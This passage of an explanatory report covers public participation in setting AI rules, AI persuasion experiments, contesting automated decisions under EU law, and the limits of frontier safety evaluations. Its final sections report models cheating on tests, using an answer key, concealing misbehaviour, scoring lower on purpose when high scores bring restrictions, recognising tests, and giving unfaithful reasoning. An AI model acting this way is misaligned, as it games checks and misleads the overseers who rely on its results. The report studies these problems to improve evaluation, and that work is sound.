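A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, while one with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores about 0.48. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with roughly 85% support in both groups. The researchers had no principled reason for that figure. It resulted from adding statements until the public list contained 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

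The public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who compared them saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test for stereotypes.

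It also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the lower match may reflect what the participants wanted, since they had voted for an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their views.

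Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this was still an open question. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, participants had voted for an AI that learns from its mistakes, which became an instruction to choose the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, it claimed to learn and improve continuously, but a model's knowledge stays fixed until its developer trains it again. Training a model by choosing between its answers rewards it for sounding as if it learns, without giving it any new ability to learn. The participants' wish was reasonable, but they would have needed technical knowledge to see that this kind of training couldn't fulfil it.

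### What participants could decide

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could propose and vote on principles. The researchers decided which statements were in scope, where to set the cut-off and how to word the results. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so. Participants had no say in the rest of the training data, or in whether and how Anthropic would use the model.

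The participants also had no influence over the questions that divided them most. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so the researchers dropped them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to balance conflicting principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a form of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores lets either group block a statement that most of its members dislike, but it doesn't give smaller minorities this protection. If 5% of each group strongly objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.90 and easily pass.

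Later exercises reached more countries. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. This gave them some influence over a frontier developer's rules, but OpenAI chose which changes to adopt. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI says it didn't show these to other participants, so they couldn't support or oppose each other's criteria as people could on Polis.

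The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds of questions, held about every two months, to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. People answer through an AI interface that also asks for their reasons. According to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, nearly half of respondents in one round wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most thought the companies building AI should be held responsible first. An eighth round, described in the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they wanted from AI.

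Unlike a single vote, repeated surveys can show how opinion changes as people gain experience of AI. But developers and governments can ignore the results. In its review of the year, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* concedes that oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

None of these exercises was a citizens' assembly, whose members typically meet over several days, question experts and argue before they decide. Huang and colleagues think that discussion among their participants might have produced more considered views. Discussion would also have made the choice of who briefed them more important.

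### Persuasion by AI

An organiser might have an AI system give the briefing, since it is cheap and can answer any question as many times as needed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful. Most of the researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They first published the study in June and have since added a follow-up.

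In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

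| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by about four points.

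The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under those limits it also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate.

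People mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. They were hardly more likely to see persuaders who made more false claims as dishonest, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones did. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

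Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is more reassuring for election campaigns, where people have time to reconsider, than for panels, which often vote within hours or days of their briefing.

Suppose a panel of 20 starts with 5 members in favour of a proposal and 15 against. In the experiments, 48% of initial opponents were in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders. At those rates, the AI would win over about seven opponents, giving the proposal a 12 to 8 majority. A human persuader would win over four or five, which would produce a tie at best. This assumes that nobody moves the other way and that members don't influence each other, although members of a real panel would influence each other.

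The AI systems in the experiments were trying to persuade, while a briefing is supposed to inform. But Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so the two may look much the same to a panel member. A briefing could shift opinion just by containing 30 facts for one side and 10 for the other. Most of the questions in the experiments were about policy, where people need no technical skill to have a view, so asking a panel only what it wants doesn't protect it from persuasion.

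Organisers could limit the length and speed of AI briefings and have someone check the claims before members see them. They could also have a second system argue the other side, since debate has helped human judges in some experiments. However, a slower briefing also gives members less true information. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a system with aims of its own could try to persuade its auditors, who might not be able to impose such limits.

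### Juries and patient panels

Juries are a well-known example of ordinary people judging matters beyond their expertise. Jurors with no medical training decide whether a surgeon was negligent, and people mostly accept the result because of the rules jurors work under. Each side calls its own experts and can question the other's. In many courts, a judge can exclude unreliable expert evidence, and jurors may not do their own research. Evidence is presented at the speed of human speech, and each side has a chance to reply.

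Some of these rules address what made AI so persuasive in the experiments. An opposing lawyer can challenge one of the 37 claims, and a judge can stop a witness who floods the court with detail. A panel on AI could adopt similar rules without its members having to study machine learning.

Other features of a trial would be harder to copy. Expert witnesses are supposed to have no stake in the outcome, but many of the people who know a frontier model best work for its developer. A jury also judges past events, usually in one case, whereas a panel on a general-purpose model would have to consider uses that nobody has tried yet. Courts enforce their verdicts, but none of the developers in these exercises had promised to follow participants' decisions.

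Patient panels are a closer match in one respect, because they usually leave the question of whether a drug works to a trial. They advise on what the trial should measure and which side effects are worth tolerating. This could have helped in Kenya, where the researchers were unsure of the right outcome to measure for a tool used across all of primary care. Patients could have said, without understanding the model, whether they cared most about recovering quickly, avoiding a return visit or paying less.

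### Wishes that depend on facts

This division of labour, in which the public chooses the goals and experts or tests establish the facts, fails when people need the facts to know what they want. For example, one of the 21 example statements in Collective Constitutional AI is that an AI should be "obedient to the user". Most people who like that goal would probably change their minds if they learned that an obedient model would help a stranger make a weapon.

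People can sometimes deal with this by stating conditions in advance. Suppose a health service wants software to decide which patients get early surgery. A panel dislikes the loss of human judgement but would accept it if the software saved at least 50 lives a year. The panel has done its part, but someone still has to estimate how many lives the software would save. The service's doctors expect 20, and the software itself predicts 80.

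If the software has made such forecasts more accurately than the doctors, the panel has a reason to believe it. But the panel's condition is then a weak check, because the system under review supplies the number that determines whether it passes. If that number is wrong, whether by accident or because the system has learned to favour its own use, the panel can't tell. A second system can help the panel catch the error only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

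The health service could run a trial and count the deaths, though this would take time and some patients would die if the software turned out to be worse. A panel deciding whether a company should build a much more capable model couldn't do the same, because running the trial would require building the model.

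## Can people contest a decision whose reasoning nobody can follow?

A public panel can help set a system's rules, but someone whose loan or benefit claim the system has refused wants that decision changed. In the European Union, she has a legal right to an explanation and often a right to challenge the result. Both rights are easier to use when somebody can follow the system's reasoning.

### European law

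The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. In contract and consent cases, she can still contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

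Credit agencies usually calculate a score, and the lender decides who gets a loan. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it counts as one when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer, keep or end a contract.

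In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed her credit as very good and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

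The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the software used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow them. But a company can't refuse to explain a calculation because it is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

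An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same calculation produced over a year. She could have used these to check the company's account. A plain explanation is easier to understand, but she has to trust that it is true.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act also lets someone affected by a decision ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so an official who simply follows the software can't avoid it by signing off on the decision. It applies only to certain listed uses and doesn't give people the power to change the decision.

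It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't change it. Article 86 apparently kept that date, because it isn't in the chapter that the European Union partly postponed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk won't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Until then, a bank could answer a request by saying that it has no high-risk system.

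### Two ways to explain a model

Much explanation software treats a model as a black box, varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. Two of the most common methods are counterfactual explanations and feature attribution.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with an income of €2,600 instead of €2,400, you would have got the loan". The Court suggested roughly this kind of explanation.

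Feature attribution estimates how much each input pushed the result up or down. In a popular version called LIME, software invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula to the results:

estimated chance of repayment ≈ *a* × income + *b* × existing debt + *c* × size of loan + …

If *b* is negative, more debt lowers the estimate for people like her. The formula may be quite wrong for people unlike her.

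Both methods give an applicant some idea of what to change before she applies again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that these methods are much less useful to someone who thinks the decision was wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a nearly identical applicant with €50 more income would have got the loan. If people that similar should get the same answer, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

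LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. That would suggest the model's estimates are off somewhere near her case, but nearly every model is wrong somewhere, and the decision about her could still be correct. Her intuition could also be mistaken. A bank has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise alike.

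### What can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards.

A wrong input is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. If a bank's records on a loan applicant include someone else's missed payments, and the model approves the loan once the bank removes them, the bank has no reason to stand by its refusal.

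People can also contest a decision by presenting relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A conventional model accepts only a fixed set of inputs, so a person has to evaluate this evidence. A large language model could read the drafts, but then the same system that flagged the student may also decide her appeal.

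The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, including the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Imagine that a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If she should have got the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if not, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

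chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

The bank could fairly reply that most of the models reach the same decision it did, so this evidence is strongest when they split about evenly. It also can't reveal a mistake that all 100 models make. A bank can retrain a small credit model 100 times, but nobody would retrain a frontier model that often to settle one loan. The bank could use several companies' models instead, but they wouldn't come from the same training process, which Freiesleben and colleagues require, and they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

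Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. They want applicants to see their data, submit more, find out how far equally good models disagree, and try a limited number of alternative inputs. They acknowledge that this could be expensive and could expose company secrets, but they question whether an organisation that can't support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

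Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want an accurate decision. They leave for future work the cases where one side may not, such as a lender that profits from refusing some good customers or a student who did cheat.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan with repayments of €300 a month. She earns €2,400 a month and already pays €420 a month on other debts. She could contest the refusal on three grounds.

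She might find a wrong input. She asks for her data under Article 15 and sees two missed payments that belong to another customer with the same name. She sends her bank statements, and the bank corrects the record and runs the model again. If the answer changes, she should get the loan. If it doesn't, she at least knows the error wasn't the only reason for the refusal.

She might find that the bank broke a rule, which would be grounds for contesting the decision however well the model predicts who will repay. The refusal letter says that her repayments would exceed the bank's limit of 35% of income, but anyone can check that the correct figure is (420 + 300) ÷ 2,400, or 30%. The rule could also be a law, such as the GDPR's ban on most automated decisions that rely on data about someone's health or religion.

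Or she might learn that a colleague with the same income and debts got the loan she was refused. As with the counterfactual, this shows only that one of the two decisions may be wrong. Her case is much stronger if the bank reruns her application with only her sex changed and gets a different answer. She could then complain of discrimination, which can be unlawful even if the model's forecast about her is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues treat discrimination as a separate, ethical ground for contesting a decision. A regulator or campaign group could look for a wider pattern by calculating an impact ratio.

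She could make all three arguments without knowing anything about the model's internals, and they would work just as well against a system that predicts defaults better than any banker. But the bank must have kept the data it used and the rule it applied, and must still be able to run the same version of the model. If its supplier has since updated the model, a different answer may be due to the update rather than the correction.

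### When the grounds run out

A hospital uses a system that recommends treatments for heart disease. Over several years, patients who followed its advice have lived longer than similar patients whose specialists chose the treatment. For one patient the system recommends drugs, but her specialists would operate. Her data are correct, the hospital followed its rules, and the system gives the same advice to patients like her. Its recommendation also accounts for everything she wanted to add. Nobody can work out why it recommends drugs.

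A counterfactual might show that the system would have recommended surgery if the patient were three years younger. That could be true without giving her doctors any reasoning they could dispute.

The hospital could let the specialists hear appeals, but that may not help. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the specialists in 80%, their mistakes are unrelated, and each case has two options:

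- system right, specialists wrong: 90% × 20% = 18%
- specialists right, system wrong: 10% × 80% = 8%

The AI system and the specialists disagree in 26 cases out of 100. If the specialists upheld every appeal, they would correct eight mistakes and make 18 new ones. If they rejected every appeal, eight patients would get the wrong treatment. Unless they can tell which of the disputed decisions are mistakes, hearing appeals won't reduce the number of mistakes.

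The patient can still decline the drugs without understanding the system, although she can't make the hospital operate. She can also argue that the system's good record doesn't apply to her. If only 12 of the 20,000 patients in that record had her kidney disease, the average outcome is weak evidence of how she would do, and a reviewer can check how many had it by counting.

The law may not help her much. Article 22 covers decisions made without human involvement, but her doctors make the final choice. The Court's reasoning in SCHUFA might extend to doctors who always follow the system, but hers disagree with the system. Article 86 covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but AI in medical devices is mostly on a separate list.

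Patients could also challenge the hospital's use of the system instead of a single recommendation. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on regulating and designing AI about the difference between explaining a decision and contesting it. The experts considered a French welfare agency's fraud detection software from the viewpoints of the agency and a person it had flagged. From the interviews, the researchers distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and courts from other routes for complaints. They also note that the EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI call for other measures, such as good records and audits, when nobody can explain a system's output. A patients' group could demand the hospital's outcome figures and an independent check of them. This might show whether the system should stay in use, but not whether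 it was right about one patient.

### Reasons that a model gives for itself

A large language model can explain its decision in clear prose, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the decision.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, summarises two earlier studies of whether models' explanations are faithful to how they reached their answers. In one, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the feature that had triggered the stereotype. In the other, faithfulness varied by task and was often worse in larger models.

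In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They planted hints in the questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

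The hint test may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down but may need to write out the steps to solve a long problem. Even so, someone contesting a decision can't assume that the stated reason influenced it. The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", so an organisation that merely forwards the model's account can't be sure it has met the standard.

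A what-if test can partly check a model's stated reason for a decision. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is that she had been in her job for only eight months, the bank can change this to five years and run the application ten more times. If the model still refuses her, either that wasn't the real reason or another reason was enough by itself. Having the reason in writing also gives the applicant something to contest. If she proves that her job history isn't too short, the bank has to reverse the decision or defend it on different grounds, whatever happened inside the model.

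To contest a decision, people need a reason specific enough to dispute. Veldanda imagines a model rejecting two equally qualified candidates. One is told that he hasn't shown experience of leading teams across departments, which he can dispute. The other is told only that she doesn't "appear to meet the current requirements", which gives her nothing specific to contest.

To find out whether models do this, Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The prompts in each pair differed only in a person's name or group. Each prompt stated the decision, and the model had to justify it. Five models answered, producing 400 pairs of explanations. Software then compared the explanations' length, tone, reading level and other features.

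The paper reports significant differences on all eight measures, but this is weak evidence of bias. Veldanda tested whether the size of the gap between the two explanations was above zero, regardless of which group came out ahead. Almost any two differently worded texts would pass that test.

The more useful figures show which group got more. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, though that comparison used only eight pairs of prompts. The paper found no significant difference in either direction by race or age. Of the 25 comparisons of this kind, four were significant at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. No people rated the explanations, so we don't know whether readers would find the shorter ones less useful.

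Qwen3 32B occasionally gave an explanation of fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. Telling models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain themselves equally well to everyone, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. An organisation that uses such a model can check for very short explanations without understanding the model, and can set a minimum for what every refusal letter must contain.

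### Teaching experts what a system knows

The heart specialists couldn't work out why the system preferred drugs, but experts can sometimes learn from a system that outperforms them. The best-known evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in it that people didn't already have:

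1. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts.
2. They discarded concepts that already appeared in human games, and those that another AI system couldn't learn from examples.
3. They asked four leading grandmasters to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts.
4. They showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions, then tested them on new puzzles.

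All four grandmasters did better on the last set of puzzles than on the first, with gains of roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. The study was very small, and each player saw only about a dozen puzzles per round, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. There was also no comparison group, and part of what the players learned may have been to expect strange moves.

The result still counts against the idea that people can never understand what a superhuman system knows. But it doesn't refute Yampolskiy's narrower claim that some decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, because the researchers discarded concepts that were too hard to teach to another AI system. They showed that some superhuman ideas can be taught, but didn't establish what share can be.

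The grandmasters didn't need a complete explanation of AlphaZero, and the woman who was refused a loan doesn't need a complete explanation of the bank's model. The Court doesn't require one either.

The heart specialists would have a harder time than the grandmasters, because they would have to follow patients for years to test a new concept. Researchers would also have to find the concept inside the system first, and the patient needs her answer before her treatment starts.

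## Do frontier safety evaluations face the same limits?

Developers use frontier safety evaluations to check models against their capability thresholds. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving supervisors. These evaluations come from the same field as the doubts about ethics tools, so it's fair to ask whether the doubts apply to them too.

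### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could break into a business's network without human help. The evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. Security experts write a set of tasks, from easy to very hard. In each one, the model has to get into a practice computer and retrieve a secret code.
2. Testers try to get the best performance they can out of the model. They use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, give it suitable tools, and let it attempt each task many times.
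3. A program checks whether the model has returned the right code.
4. The company compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand, and adds safeguards if the model has reached it.

Testers call the second step elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will probably fail if a tester tries once, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

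A model's score also depends on the software around it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with a specialised set-up. The lower score is better for comparing companies, but someone assessing danger would want the higher one, because a criminal would also look for whatever set-up works best.

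This kind of test seems to need less human judgement than an ethics audit. The model either retrieves the code or doesn't, whereas an auditor has to decide whether a gap in interview rates is fair. The marking program can be far simpler than the model, like the program that checks a Lean proof. But people still choose the tasks, decide how much ability is dangerous, and judge whether the model followed the rules when it succeeded. Success is also better evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't, since a model may fail only because its testers were poor.

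METR turns results of this kind into a "time horizon". As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The hours measure how long experts take, not how long the model runs.

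### Dangers outside the test set

Testers can evaluate a model without a list of its customers, but any set of tasks covers only a sample of the abilities they have thought to look for.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They give three reasons:

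- Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. Models can answer multiple-choice questions using shortcuts, for example.
- Good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models trained to sound warmer made mistakes such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable versions.
- Testers can't anticipate every failure. Simply rewording a harmful request has sometimes been enough to get past a safeguard.

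Running more tests provides only limited assurance. If testers send a model 1,000 requests and it never responds dangerously, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous responses is below about 0.3%, provided the test requests resemble those of real users. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous responses daily.

Outside testers often have little time and few tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days before its release in September, and looked only at how the model might affect AI research. METR says it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold and didn't try to assess the model's alignment.

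The choice of tasks can also change the apparent rate of progress. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises the implied growth over a year from roughly tenfold to roughly seventeenfold. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but says they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

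The writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that machine-marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that, when their own staff use AI, it handles much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. Employees may not try as hard as testers to get the best out of a model, which could explain part of the gap. If Naam is right, these benchmarks overstate what models can do. In a danger test, that is safer than understating it, but it makes the benchmarks a bad basis for forecasts.

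The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, looked at the same problem from outside the safety field. For *Under the radar?* (2024), it interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish by themselves that a model is safe in real-world conditions, partly because customers can undo a model's safety features by training it further. The institute wants tests for specific uses, designed around what regulators need to know, along with incident reporting and monitoring after release. It also wants affected people to help design the tests, though few of them did so at the time.

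The institute thought evaluations were, at the time, most useful for exploring risks and least useful as a condition for selling a model. Its interviewees said results didn't always change what companies did. Results have since changed some decisions, including OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company made that decision itself.

### Eleven hours or 270

Automatic marking broke down when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, it means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task doesn't allow. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

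| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

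There is no clearly right way to score a run in which the model cheated. Marking it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and marking it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. If the test is for dangerous hacking skills, finding faults in the test environment is itself evidence of those skills.

METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but not the simple pass or fail that makes these tests attractive, and part of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also have blocked conclusions that relied on its confidential information, so METR warned the public not to treat the work as formal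 oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, treats the model as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement.

The tasks had also become too short. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks and people to time on them. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 270 hours would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. People might still be able to check the finished work, unlike the million lines of code that nobody can review, but they can't quickly create and time the tasks needed for the measurement.

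METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

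Closer access doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that development was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Outsiders can't easily form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

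### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models now behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that developers have published about their own models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking and used the answer key instead of doing the research. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

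A model may recognise a test more often than its written output shows. Anthropic developed a method for reading a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of the time in a test for destructive behaviour. It found them in under 1% of ordinary conversations, which came from users who had agreed to the research. These figures don't show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, because Anthropic didn't measure its behaviour on matching tasks outside a test.

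A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. The researchers trained models not to scheme, meaning not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour became less common, but the models also became more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who describe the study, point out that it didn't measure how the models behave in ordinary use.

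Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of tendencies than for tests of abilities. A model can hide a bad tendency just by behaving well during the test, as a model without that tendency would. Hiding an ability requires the model to perform worse than it could, and testers can look for signs of that.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did so, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models seem much better behaved, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

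### Narrower safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose limiting what companies claim on the basis of tests, without waiting for tests that models can't recognise. They start with a simple subtraction:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a company claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of cases, and tests find 5%. If the rate in ordinary use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, the true rate is 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

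Averaging more results can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose auditors score two models on equal numbers of test-like and ordinary tasks. One behaves well on every test-like task and badly on every ordinary one, and the other behaves well on half of each. Both average 50%, so the auditors have to report the two settings separately to tell the models apart.

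How much of a claim survives depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Claim based on a test | If the model behaves differently in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | It still holds for the conditions that testers used |
| The model does this in 5% of cases | The figure is only a rough guide, and more useful if auditors know which way the difference runs |
| The model does this in fewer than 10% of cases | It may be false even though the model passed |
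| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | Readers should treat it as weaker until someone can |

To estimate the difference, auditors would run matching tasks that look like ordinary use and remove suspected clues one at a time. After that, they would publish the narrower claim beside the original. They could do much of this without access to the model's internals.

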